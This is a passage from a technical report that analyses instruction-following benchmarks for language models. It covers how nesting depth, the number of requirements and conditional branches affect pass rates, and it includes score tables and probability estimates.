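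A more mundane cause of failure is the code block that chat models often put around JSON, with a row of three backticks above and below it. A chat window displays the block as a grey box, but a strict parser stops at the first backtick. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a pipeline that asked for JSON only and validated each reply strictly. Wrapped JSON was the most common failure. When Verma removed the backticks from 681 wrapped replies and validated them again, only 48.0% passed. The rest also broke another rule, most often a limit on field length, that the parser's error message had not mentioned.

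Mao and Chen don't say how their checker treats these marks. The sample code for the news brief would reject a wrapped brief and count all five requirements as failed, though the released checkers may remove the marks first. The sample prompts ask for "a JSON object" and don't forbid a code block. Verma's models wrapped their JSON even when told to return nothing else, so some of the models in IFHierBench very likely wrapped theirs too.

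These are real failures for a developer whose program can't remove the marks, but removing them takes only a line or two of code, and the drop at depth 1 may be overstated for developers who can do so. Verma's result suggests that removing the marks would recover some of the lost responses and expose a second fault in others, but only rerunning the test would show the proportion. Removing the marks could also change how the models compare, because some wrap their output more than others.

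### Gemini 3 Flash

Mao and Chen single out Gemini 3 Flash as failing in the opposite way from four of the other models. DeepSeek R1, Gemma, Kimi and Qwen often meet many of a prompt's requirements but rarely all of them, so their per-requirement rates are well above their all-pass rates. Gemini's overall per-requirement rate, 24.1%, is below its all-pass rate of 33.2%. Mao and Chen conclude that when Gemini fails, it tends to miss the outer structure and therefore every requirement inside it.

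The comparison behind this conclusion is misleading, because Gemini's per-requirement rate is the higher of the two at each separate depth:

| Gemini 3 Flash | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass rate | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| Per-requirement rate | 80.4% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 7.9% | 24.1% |

Gemini's per-requirement rate is below its all-pass rate only in the last column. Deep prompts have many more requirements (the next section estimates how many), so they count more toward the overall per-requirement rate, and Gemini does worst on them. If each depth had equal weight, Gemini's per-requirement rate would be 38.2%, above its all-pass rate.

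Even so, Mao and Chen's account of how Gemini fails seems to be correct. The better evidence is how few requirements Gemini met in its imperfect responses. At depth 3, it met every requirement on nine of the 150 prompts. If those nine prompts had an average number of requirements, they account for 6.0 of the 7.9 percentage points in its per-requirement rate. That leaves 1.9 points for the other 141 responses, so they met about 2% of their requirements. The same calculation gives about half for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and about a third for Kimi K2.5. A typical failed response from Gemini missed almost every requirement, including the outermost ones.

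When Gemini's structure was readable, it passed between 78% and 86% of the five hardest types of requirement and beat Claude Opus 4.6 on length in characters. Since it still scored 2% on most deep prompts, it probably has one recurring fault that ruins whole responses. Wrapped JSON could be that fault if deeper prompts ask for JSON as the outermost format more often than shallow ones do.

The temperature setting may also have contributed. Mao and Chen ran Gemini at temperature 0, so the model always picked the likeliest next word. In its *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Google strongly recommends leaving the temperature of these models at 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex reasoning tasks. A response that loops inside a JSON string never reaches the closing brace, so it can't be parsed. A related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a similar problem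 on a flat test, where it used the required answer markers in only 46.9% of its responses. Vasileva found that it tended to meet every requirement when it did use them.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 6.0% at depth 3 in this test, but this is weak evidence that it can't handle three levels of nesting. A rerun at the recommended temperature, with code marks removed before parsing, would be much more informative.

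### Other limits of the test

The seven models didn't run under equal conditions. Mao and Chen set the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to high, and left their temperature at the default because the services don't allow changes. The other five ran at temperature 0. This looks like a large advantage for the two leaders, but it may be smaller than it seems. Google states that Gemini 3 Flash also defaults to high when a developer doesn't choose a level of thinking, and DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model as well. DeepSeek R1 still passed only 5.3% of the prompts at depth 1, so reasoning before answering isn't enough by itself. (What the two leaders' reasoning looked like is a matter for the section on planning.)

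Qwen and Gemma ran on a single graphics card, in versions compressed to 4 bits per weight. This compression saves memory but can reduce accuracy. It probably isn't the main cause of their low scores, because Gemma still scored higher than DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, which are far larger and ran on hosted services. But the full versions of Qwen and Gemma might do better.

The prompts also become harder to read as they get deeper, because each new level adds another phrase to locate the requirement. The depth-3 sample contains the sentence "The following positions in the value of key 'Sources' have specific requirements: 2." A developer would write that the second source must be in lowercase. Some of the decline in accuracy with depth may therefore come from models misunderstanding the clumsy wording.

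That sentence and its checker may also not match. In their list of requirement types, Mao and Chen count positions in a list from zero, which would make position 2 the third item. Unless the program converts the number before it writes the prompt, a model that puts the second item in lowercase would follow the prompt but fail the check. Such an error would affect only nested prompts, because only they contain lists.

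None of these limits plausibly explains the whole pattern. Accuracy drops sharply at depth 1 for all seven models, regardless of their settings, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and the weakest four is much too wide for phrasing to explain. The limits matter more for the exact size of the drop and the positions of individual models, especially Gemini 3 Flash.

### Results from other models and other tests

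Results by depth don't seem to exist for models newer than these seven. There are overall scores for several others, though most of them are older. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, used IFHierBench to evaluate a training method for small models, and for comparison they ran existing models on it too. (The first author, Bosi Wen, also led the work on ComplexBench.)

| Model | All-pass rate | Per-requirement rate |
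|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 22.8% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 44.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 17.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.3% | 33.7% |

All of them are far behind GPT-5.5. Several have all-pass rates around 15%, as DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3.6 35B and Kimi K2.5 did in the original test. This is probably because flat (depth 0) prompts make up a quarter of IFHierBench, so a model that passes 60% of them and no nested prompts scores 15%. Flat prompts account for 13 points of Kimi K2.5's overall rate of 14.7%, for instance. An overall score around 15% shows that a model rarely gets a whole nested prompt right, but almost nothing else about how well it handles nesting.

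Gemini 2.5 Pro met 46.7% of the requirements, almost twice as many as the newer Gemini 3 Flash, although it got fewer prompts entirely right. Something specific to Gemini 3 Flash, or to the way it was run, therefore seems a more likely cause of its faulty containers than a general inability of Google's models to produce nested structures.

Wen and colleagues also wrote their own test, and its scores fall much less with nesting. Its requirements can apply to the whole response, to every unit of one kind (such as each paragraph), to a unit in a certain position, or to units that meet a condition. They count a requirement as nested when it combines these selections, as in "the final sentence of every paragraph". Scores are lower on nested requirements than on whole-response ones by 10 points for Seed 2.0 Pro (75.1% to 64.9%), 15 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 points for GPT-4.1 and 21 points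 for Qwen3 8B. In IFHierBench, the first level alone lowered the per-requirement rates by 29 to 51 points.

The difference in scoring probably explains part of that contrast. In the ScopeIF test, a language model finds the passage that a requirement applies to and, where necessary, writes a small program to count what is in it. This checker can recognize a title whether the model being tested put it in bold or after a number, and it agreed with human verdicts on 93.5% of requirements. With this more flexible scoring, nested requirements still fail more often than global ones, but the drop is much smaller. The comparison is rough, because the two tests use different models and different kinds of requirement. Nesting also doesn't explain every failure in ScopeIF. Seed 2.0 Pro did worse on requirements that apply to every unit of a kind (59.8%) than on nested ones. A rule for each paragraph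 gives a model many chances to fail, even at a single level.

*Structure-BiEval* (early 2026), which measures structure and content separately, reports that scores fall sharply only beyond three levels of nesting. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.93 on simple tasks and 0.69 on nested ones. DeepSeek R1 lost 67.6% of its score on nested tasks, while the conventional DeepSeek V3.1 lost about 24%. Like IFHierBench, *Structure-BiEval* found DeepSeek R1 weak on nested output, but its results don't support the idea that the first level is a natural breaking point for language models.

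The most direct challenge comes from *LIFT*, which introduces a benchmark and tests GPT-5.5 and several newer models on it. In each task, a model drafts a document on a given topic. Most tasks supply an outline of headings and attach requirements to individual sections, for example that the section on history must be in German. In this report's terms, those requirements have a depth of at least 1. The other tasks have no outline, and every requirement applies to the whole response. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages that include partial credit.

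| Model | Requirements on sections | Requirements on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

For all but the smallest model in this table, the order is the reverse of IFHierBench's. GPT-5.5 appears in both tests, so a change of model can't explain the reversal. On IFHierBench, it met 95.2% of flat requirements and about 60% of those in depth-1 prompts. On the drafting tasks, it did nearly perfectly section by section and much worse on whole documents.

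Nesting is easy in the drafting tasks because the containers are Markdown headings and the prompt includes the complete outline for the model to copy. The model doesn't have to write valid JSON or work out the structure. The flat tasks may also be unusually hard, because all of a flat task's requirements apply to the same text and the program that generates the tasks doesn't check whether those requirements conflict.

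The high scores for sections are also somewhat generous. A language model judges whether the requirements on content are met, and when the researchers compared its verdicts with human ones, it passed 45 of the 78 passages that people had rejected. The scores also give partial credit, so they can be high even when few documents meet every requirement. If a document has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 96% chance of meeting each, it will meet all of them only 44% of the time. The scores therefore show that placing a requirement inside a section needn't make it harder to meet, and that the kind of container matters a great deal, but not that GPT-5.5 would have a high all-pass rate on nested prompts.

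GPT-5 nano, an apparent exception, scored higher on flat tasks than on sections. This seems to be due to the number of requirements in the prompt rather than where they apply, since the tasks with outlines have roughly ten times as many requirements as the flat ones. Among tasks with ten requirements or fewer, every model except Qwen 3.8 did significantly worse on the flat ones.

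## How much of the decline comes from the number of requirements

Deeper prompts tend to contain more requirements, and a longer list of requirements lowers the all-pass rate even if every item on it is easy. If a model meets each of *n* requirements with probability *p*, and success on one has no bearing on the others, its chance of meeting all of them is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ met}) = p^n$$

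| Chance of meeting each requirement | 1 requirement | 5 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 89% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 54% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 28% | 15% |

A model that meets each requirement 95% of the time will meet all of them in about half of the prompts that have 12. To meet all 12 in 90% of prompts, it would need to meet each one 99.1% of the time.

In this formula, prompts with more requirements are harder only because they offer more chances to fail (compounding). The success rate per requirement, *p*, stays the same. But *p* might also fall as requirements are added, if the model handles each one worse when there are many (load). Checking whether *p* falls therefore helps to tell the two effects apart.

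### Flat prompts with up to twelve requirements

Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation (August 2026) measures both effects without any nesting. A typical prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight characters, with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and without the letter "e". A program draws one to twelve requirements from 36 types and discards combinations that no text could satisfy, which make up about 98% of draws at twelve requirements. Word counts and other settings come from the same ranges at every list length, so individual requirements don't get stricter as the list grows. Fifteen models answered the prompts, which produced 369,753 checks.

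Averaged over the models, the per-requirement rate with *k* requirements follows a simple curve:

$$\text{per-requirement rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added requirement reduces the share of requirements the models meet to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight requirements, and it predicted the shares for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. On prompts with eight requirements, the models met about 41% of the requirements, but they met all eight on only 5.7% of prompts. The share of prompts on which GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met every requirement fell below half at seven requirements. For 12 of the 15 models, that share fell below half at three or fewer.

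The average hides large differences between models. The last column gives each model's own version of the 0.922, fitted to its first eight rates.

| Model | 1 requirement | 4 | 8 | 12 | Decay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 0.973 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 0.947 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 0.944 |
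| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 0.863 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 0.721 |

A high factor means that performance falls slowly, even if it starts low, as it does for Llama 3.1 405B. A single factor also doesn't fit the best models well over the whole range. GPT-5.5's factor implies a score of 73% with twelve requirements, but the model scored 53%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a similar pattern from a 2025 test with 10 to 500 keyword rules, in which the strongest models' performance stayed stable up to a point and then declined sharply.

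The lowest factors are partly due to limits on output length. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), which for some had to cover both the reasoning and the answer. A model that runs out of tokens fails many requirements at once, which looks like an inability to handle a long list. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under that limit and second when Vasileva raised it to 16,384. In a later control run with a different output budget, DeepSeek V4 Pro's factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877, and its all-pass rate fell below half at five requirements instead of three.

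Vasileva also checked whether particular requirements interfere with one another. For each pair, she measured how strongly failures on one were associated with failures on the other, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. The few strong links came from requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks a rule about sentence count and usually also breaks an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word.

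Even when requirements are nearly independent, raising the average rate to a power underestimates how often a response meets all of them. The average at eight requirements is 40.7%, and 0.407<sup>8</sup> is 0.08%, about seventy times lower than the actual 5.7%. Differences between models explain part of this gap. GPT-5.5's rate of 80.2% gives 17% when raised to the eighth power, most of the others give almost zero, and the average of all 15 results is about 1.5%. Differences between requirement types also contribute, because a prompt that happens to contain eight easy requirements has a much better chance than the average suggests. Shared failures, such as a missing answer marker that spoils every check on a response, contribute too.

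The order of the requirements hardly mattered. The program shuffled them, and their position in the list explained less than 0.1% of the variation in results. In nested prompts, the innermost requirements tend to come last, but this result makes it unlikely that position alone causes models to fail them.

Load affects some types of requirement more than others. Accuracy fell from its baseline twice as fast for requirements on the structure of the text, such as the number of words or sentences, as for requirements on particular words or letters. Models still avoided a forbidden word 87% of the time when they had eight or more requirements to meet. Avoiding a word takes one decision, whereas a model has to track a word count until the last sentence. Four of the five hardest types in IFHierBench involve counting, so load could reduce accuracy on its longer prompts in the same way.

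### Compounding and load in a fixed task

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its design isolates the effect of the number of requirements more cleanly. It presented each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval with every number of compatible requirements from one to ten, so the task stays the same while the list grows. It did the same with 500 short programming problems and up to six coding style rules.

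They then predicted the all-pass rate by multiplying the rates for the individual requirements. For ten requirements, the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when they measured each rate with one requirement at a time, but by only 2 points when they measured it with the other nine present. Compounding describes these results very well, provided that the rates already include the effect of load. The formula goes wrong when someone measures *p* on easy, short prompts and applies it to long ones.

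The decline from adding requirements can also occur almost entirely in one of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length in 99% and 97% of their programs when that was the only style rule, but in 20% and 2% when the prompt included five other rules.

*SWE-IF* (2025), a test on coding tasks, attributes a similar decline to success rates on individual instructions multiplying together. Most of the advanced models scored below 50 with three or more instructions, and the best scored below 90 with one. Multiplication alone would take a model from 90% with one instruction to 73% with three. A model would have to start at about 79% to fall just below 50%, so either most of these models started well below the best or each instruction became harder to follow as more were added.

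### How many requirements each depth has

To apply this to nesting, one needs to know how many requirements IFHierBench has at each depth. Mao and Chen don't report this, but the proportions can be worked out from their results. A model's overall per-requirement rate is a weighted average of its rates at the four depths:

$$r_{\text{overall}} = w_0 r_0 + w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3$$

Each weight is the share of all the benchmark's requirements that belong to prompts of that depth, so the four weights add up to 1. All seven models answered the same prompts, which means that one set of weights has to work for all of them. The best fit is 7.1%, 20.1%, 30.3% and 42.5%. For GPT-5.5 this gives

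$$0.071 \times 95.2 + 0.201 \times 59.8 + 0.303 \times 59.7 + 0.425 \times 66.9 = 65.3$$

which is exactly the published figure. The other six also fit:

| Model | Overall rate from the weights | Published overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 22.5% | 22.4% |
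| Kimi K2.5 | 33.1% | 33.0% |

The close fit also supports the earlier inference that the per-requirement rate counts requirements on missing parts as failures. If the rate left them out, the weights would depend on which parts each model failed to produce, and a single set of weights would be unlikely to fit all seven models.

Each depth has 150 prompts, so the weights are proportional to the number of requirements per prompt. Compared with a depth-0 prompt, a depth-1 prompt has about 2.8 times as many requirements, a depth-2 prompt about 4.3 times as many, and a depth-3 prompt about 6 times as many. Because the published rates are rounded, the depth-3 ratio could be from roughly 5.5 to 6.5.

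Claude Opus 4.6's results on flat prompts let us calculate a minimum number of requirements per prompt. The model failed 32 of the 150 prompts, so it missed at least 32 requirements. Those misses were 7.0% of all the requirements, so the flat prompts contain at least 457, or about three each. Multiplying by the ratios gives at least 9 requirements per prompt at depth 1, 13 at depth 2 and 18 at depth 3. Vasileva's longest prompts have twelve.

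### What the number of requirements predicts

A depth-3 prompt has as many requirements as six depth-0 prompts. If nesting made no difference, passing it would be like passing six depth-0 prompts, so a model's all-pass rate at depth 3 would be its depth-0 rate to the sixth power. For GPT-5.5, that is 0.867<sup>6</sup>, or 42%. The table compares these predictions with the observed rates, using exponents of 2.8 for depth 1 and 4.3 for depth 2.

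| Model | Depth 1, predicted | Observed | Depth 2, predicted | Observed | Depth 3, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 49.3% | 54% | 43.3% | 42% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 42.0% | 36% | 28.0% | 24% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 38.0% | 29% | 14.0% | 17% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 27% | 10.0% | 14% | 2.0% | 6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16% | 5.3% | 6% | 2.0% | 2% | 2.7% |
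| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 3.3% | 6% | 2.0% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 13% | 7.3% | 5% | 2.0% | 1% | 1.3% |

These predictions are this report's rough estimates from the published percentages, not claims by Mao and Chen. They assume that requirements are equally easy in deep and flat prompts, that load has no effect, that failures are independent, and that all prompts of a given depth have the same number of requirements.

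Taken at face value, the number of requirements accounts for most of the decline at depth 3. GPT-5.5 loses 51 points between depth 0 and depth 3, and the prediction accounts for 44 of them. It accounts for nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's 56-point loss. Gemini 3 Flash does about three times worse than predicted, which fits the earlier evidence that something ruins entire responses. The other four models would get almost nothing right at depth 3 even if nesting itself had no effect, so their results there are weak evidence about nesting.

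At depth 1, all seven models do worse than predicted. GPT-5.5 falls short by 18 points at depth 1, 11 at depth 2 and 7 at depth 3. If each level of nesting added its own difficulty, the shortfall should grow with depth. Some extra difficulty seems to arise once, when a prompt first requires structure, and the number of requirements can account for the rest of the decline.

The good predictions at depth 3 are partly luck, however, because two errors in the estimate nearly cancel out. The estimate assumes that GPT-5.5 still meets about 95% of the individual requirements in depth-3 prompts, but it met 66.9%. The estimate also assumes that misses are independent, but GPT-5.5's misses are concentrated in some of the responses. If they were independent, it would meet all 18 requirements on less than 0.1% of prompts (0.669<sup>18</sup>), but it did so on 35.3%.

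Missing containers would produce this combination. Suppose that a share *s* of the responses have a usable structure, while the rest fail every requirement, and that in the usable ones the model meets each of 18 requirements with probability *p*. GPT-5.5's two rates at depth 3 then give two equations:

$$s \times p = 0.669 \qquad\qquad s \times p^{18} = 0.353$$

The solution is *s* = 0.69 and *p* = 0.96. About three in ten responses fail outright, and about half of the rest fail because the chance of missing a requirement compounds over 18 requirements. This value of *p* is about the same as GPT-5.5's rate on flat prompts, 95.2%. For Claude Opus 4.6, *s* = 0.65 and *p* = 0.94, compared with a flat rate of 93.0%. For the other five models, *p* at depth 3 is also no lower than the rate on flat prompts. As far as this calculation can show, a requirement three levels down is no harder to meet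 than one on the whole response, as long as the structure around it is present.

Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the calculation doesn't prove that responses fail in this all-or-nothing way. It probably also overestimates *p*, because prompts with fewer requirements than average pass more often, and some requirements in deep prompts are very easy, such as including a certain key. But only a large bias could hide a decline like the one Vasileva found, where GPT-5.5's rate fell to 53% with only twelve requirements.

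One likely reason for the contrast is that her requirements all apply to the same short text, often of 40 to 60 words. Some of her requirement types are also much harder, such as writing sentences whose word counts form a palindrome. In a nested prompt, 18 requirements may be spread over a headline, several bullets and the object that holds them, so only a few apply to each piece of text. The drafting tasks in *LIFT* support this explanation, since most models scored higher on tasks with about ten times as many requirements when these applied to separate sections. The number of requirements on one passage may affect accuracy more than the number in the whole prompt.

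### Benchmarks whose levels are counts

Some results that seem to show the effect of depth actually show the effect of the number of requirements. The levels in *FollowBench* are an early example. A more recent one is MultiCodeIF, a code generation benchmark introduced in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025). The paper describes its results as "Decreasing Adherence with Constraint Depth", but each level adds exactly one requirement to the previous prompt. The table shows results for GPT-4 on FollowBench and GPT-4o on MultiCodeIF. The MultiCodeIF figures cover only requirements about data structures.

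| Level (number of requirements) | FollowBench, all-pass | FollowBench, per-requirement | MultiCodeIF, all-pass | MultiCodeIF, per-requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 84.7% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 75.6% | 77.0% | 35.2% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 75.3% | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| 4 | 73.9% | 77.0% | 18.8% | 42.4% |
| 5 | 61.9% | 72.3% | | |

MultiCodeIF's abstract reports that GPT-4o's all-pass rate falls from 54.5% to 18.8% over four levels, a drop of about two thirds. The per-requirement rate falls by only 12 points, so load has a modest effect, and most of the decline comes from having more requirements to get right at once.

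If failures were independent, the all-pass rates would have been even lower. A rate of 42.4% on each of four requirements would give 3% for all four, but the observed rate was 18.8%. On *FollowBench*, 72.3% on each of five would give 20%, but the observed rate was 61.9%. Failures cluster in these tests too, probably because the requirements often build on one another. A prompt may require a stack, a type of list in which the program works only on the top item, and then require particular operations on that stack, so a program without a stack fails both requirements. One *FollowBench* prompt asks for five Chinese films and then for five Chinese films released before 1990, so a French film fails the first requirement whatever its date.

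*FollowBench* uses GPT-4 to judge many of the answers, which may affect the size of the decline it reports. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of code on their own prompts. With five requirements, the share of answers judged to meet all of them was 57.4% by code and 81.5% by GPT-4o. On longer lists the gap was wider, with 21.3% by code and 65.7% by GPT-4o. If GPT-4 was similarly lenient, the real decline in *FollowBench* is steeper than the published one.

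Its levels also differ in more than the number of requirements. One prompt requires a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation", and the next level limits each explanation to 20 words, which is a nested requirement. In another category, a higher level adds distracting examples to the prompt but no new requirement for the answer. An average over the categories therefore combines the effects of the number of requirements, nesting and distraction.

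### How to separate depth from count

No published test seems to hold the number of requirements fixed while varying their depth. Harada and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the count, and the same approach would work for depth. It needs pairs of prompts that differ only in where a container sits. For the news brief, such a pair could ask for these two objects:

```
{
  "story":   { "headline": "...", "summary": "..." },
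  "details": { "source": "..." }
}
```

```
{
  "story": {
    "headline": "...",
    "summary": "...",
    "details": { "source": "..." }
  }
}
```

Both versions have the same five keys, three objects and three pieces of text. The only change is that "details" has moved inside "story", so a requirement on the source, such as a limit of 30 characters, is at depth 2 in the first version and depth 3 in the second. If models did worse on the second version, depth would be the cause. To measure the effect of count, the researchers would add requirements to both versions, for example 6, 12 and 18, and see whether the difference in accuracy grows.

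The number of requirements is harder to match between depth 0 and depth 1, because a flat prompt has no containers to move. All seven models did worse than predicted at this step. The best available comparison would add easy requirements to the flat version, such as a fixed opening word, until both versions have the same number. It should also include a version with labelled sections in place of JSON, because a difference that appears only with JSON would suggest that the format is responsible, not nesting.

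The scoring should report the all-pass rate, the per-requirement rate with gating, and the rate among parts that the checker could find. Readers would then not have to infer the number of missing containers from rounded percentages, as above. The output limit should be high enough that no model reaches it. The test would also need more prompts than IFHierBench has. GPT-5.5's predicted and observed all-pass rates at depth 3 were 42% and 35%, and a study would need about 750 separate prompts in each condition to distinguish reliably between them. Matched pairs would reduce that number.

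An easier first step would be to reanalyze existing data. Mao and Chen released their prompts and checkers, and the number of requirements surely varies within each depth. Anyone with the models' responses could compare depth-2 prompts that have few requirements with depth-1 prompts that have many, or fit a model that predicts success from depth and count together. Harada and colleagues fitted a model using count alone, and its predictions for flat prompts with ten requirements were off by about 2 points.

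## When conditions are nested: finding the path that applies

A model writing the news brief has to meet every requirement in its prompt. When a prompt contains conditions, the model also has to work out which requirements to ignore. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' emails and gives it these instructions:

- If the customer asks for a refund:
  - If the customer bought the item in the last 30 days:
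    - If the item arrived damaged, apologize and promise a full refund, in exactly two sentences.
    - Otherwise, explain how to return the item, in a numbered list.
  - Otherwise, decline politely in under 60 words and mention the repair service.
- Otherwise, answer the question and don't mention refunds.

On 20 May, a customer writes that a kettle bought on 3 May arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for the money back. All three conditions on the first path hold, so the reply should be two sentences that apologize and promise a full refund. The requirements on the other three branches don't apply to this email, and some of them contradict the right answer.

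If the model gets the dates wrong and treats the purchase as too old, it will write a polite refusal that mentions the repair service. That reply can meet every requirement on its branch and still be wrong. The customer is entitled to a refund, so checking whether the reply has two sentences would be pointless. *ContractEval* (2026), a method for scoring responses against written procedures, therefore keeps only the obligations that are active for the case.

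If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, as they do for a list of requirements. A model that judges each condition correctly with probability *q* reaches the right leaf after *d* conditions with probability *q*<sup>*d*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.9 and three conditions, the chance of reaching the right leaf is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The model still has to meet the three requirements at the leaf. If it meets each 95% of the time, the chance of a correct reply is 0.729 × 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 62.5%. With six conditions, the chance of reaching the right leaf falls to 53%, and with ten it falls to 35%.

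*SemTree* (2026) shows the same effect in a working system that sorts bank customers' queries. A model answers a yes-or-no question at each node of a tree, and the answers determine the path. In the first version, 542 of the 553 wrong decisions on the test set had at least one wrong answer on the path. After repairs, the model was wrong on 3.4% of the questions, but about 14% of the final decisions were still wrong.

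The formula assumes that conditions don't get harder further down the tree. *MYOPIA* (2026), which tested models that classify images by walking a decision tree, supports this: a node's depth did not reliably predict accuracy. Average accuracy at a single node was about 82% where the tree split its cases evenly and 88% where the split was lopsided.

### Nested conditions about a video

Video-IFBench, from August 2026, is the largest recent test of nested conditions. Liu and colleagues wrote about 1,500 instructions for more than 700 videos and tested over 20 models. The instructions are of four types:

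- *Single* instructions set one task with 1 to 15 requirements.
- *Multi* instructions set several tasks, mostly with only a few requirements.
- *Selection* instructions list several conditions, of which exactly one holds, each with its own task.
- *Nested* instructions arrange conditions in a tree with exactly one valid path.

To write the conditions, a model lists facts about the video and their times, such as someone pouring water. It then makes false versions by changing a detail ("keyboard" to "screen") or negating the fact. Human annotators check the results. Every wrong path contains at least one false condition, which can be anywhere on the path. A model being tested may therefore follow a wrong path through several true conditions before it meets a false one and has to go back. The shop's instructions are easier in this respect, because a correct answer at each level rules out every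 other branch.

The scoring begins with a gate. If the response addresses the tasks on the branch that applies, *t<sub>i</sub>* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. A language model or a program then checks the *n<sub>i</sub>* requirements on that branch and counts how many the response meets, *k<sub>i</sub>*. Over *N* instructions, the two scores are

$$\text{TCSR} = \frac{t_1 k_1/n_1 + t_2 k_2/n_2 + \dots + t_N k_N/n_N}{N}$$

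$$\text{TISR} = \frac{\text{number of instructions with } t_i = 1 \text{ and } k_i = n_i}{N}$$

TCSR is the share of an instruction's requirements that the response meets, averaged across instructions so that each counts equally however many requirements it contains. TISR is the share of instructions for which the response meets every requirement. A response that follows the wrong branch scores zero on both.

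| All-pass rate (TISR) | Single | Multi | Selection | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.3% | 58.8% | 59.2% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.2% | 56.4% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, thinking | 48.5% | 52.8% | 44.9% | 28.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 44.6% | 51.1% | 38.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, no thinking | 36.5% | 40.8% | 18.9% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.7% | 43.2% | 16.9% | 7.6% |

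Gemini 3 Pro's rates look fairly similar across the instruction types, but it fails for different reasons. On single and multi instructions, it addresses the required tasks about 95% of the time, however many there are, and fails mostly on the requirements. On nested instructions, it addresses the right task only about 60% of the time, but when it does, it meets every requirement in roughly three quarters of cases, compared with 55% for single instructions. The requirements at the end of a path are therefore no harder than usual, and the main difficulty is finding the path.

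Accuracy falls in deeper trees, but by less than the formula predicts. Gemini 3 Pro addresses the right task in 64.6% of trees of depth 2 to 4 and 55.6% of trees of depth 8 to 14. For Qwen3.5 397B with thinking, the rate falls from 40.5% to 22.2%. If Gemini's 64.6% came from three independent decisions, each would be right 86% of the time, and eight such decisions would all be right only 31% of the time.

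The most likely explanation is that errors cluster by video, so a model that understands a video well tends to get all its conditions right. Liu and colleagues also measure depth by the longest branch of the tree, and the valid path may be shorter. Chance could explain Gemini's nine-point drop, because the overall scores imply that only about 200 of the instructions are nested, and the deepest group probably contains a few dozen. Qwen's 18-point drop is less likely to be due to chance.

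Both models' accuracy drops more when conditions are first introduced than when the nesting gets deeper. It falls from about 95% on unconditional tasks to 64.6% and 40.5% in the shallowest trees. On IFHierBench, the largest drop also comes at the first level of nesting.

### The number and order of branches

Liu and colleagues ran two controlled experiments on selection instructions. In one, they added wrong branches alongside the right one. In the other, they kept the same branches but moved the right one. The table gives the share of responses that addressed the right task.

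| Model | 2 branches | 3 branches | 4 branches | Right branch first | Right branch second | Right branch third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.7% | 58.0% | 56.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 54.9% |
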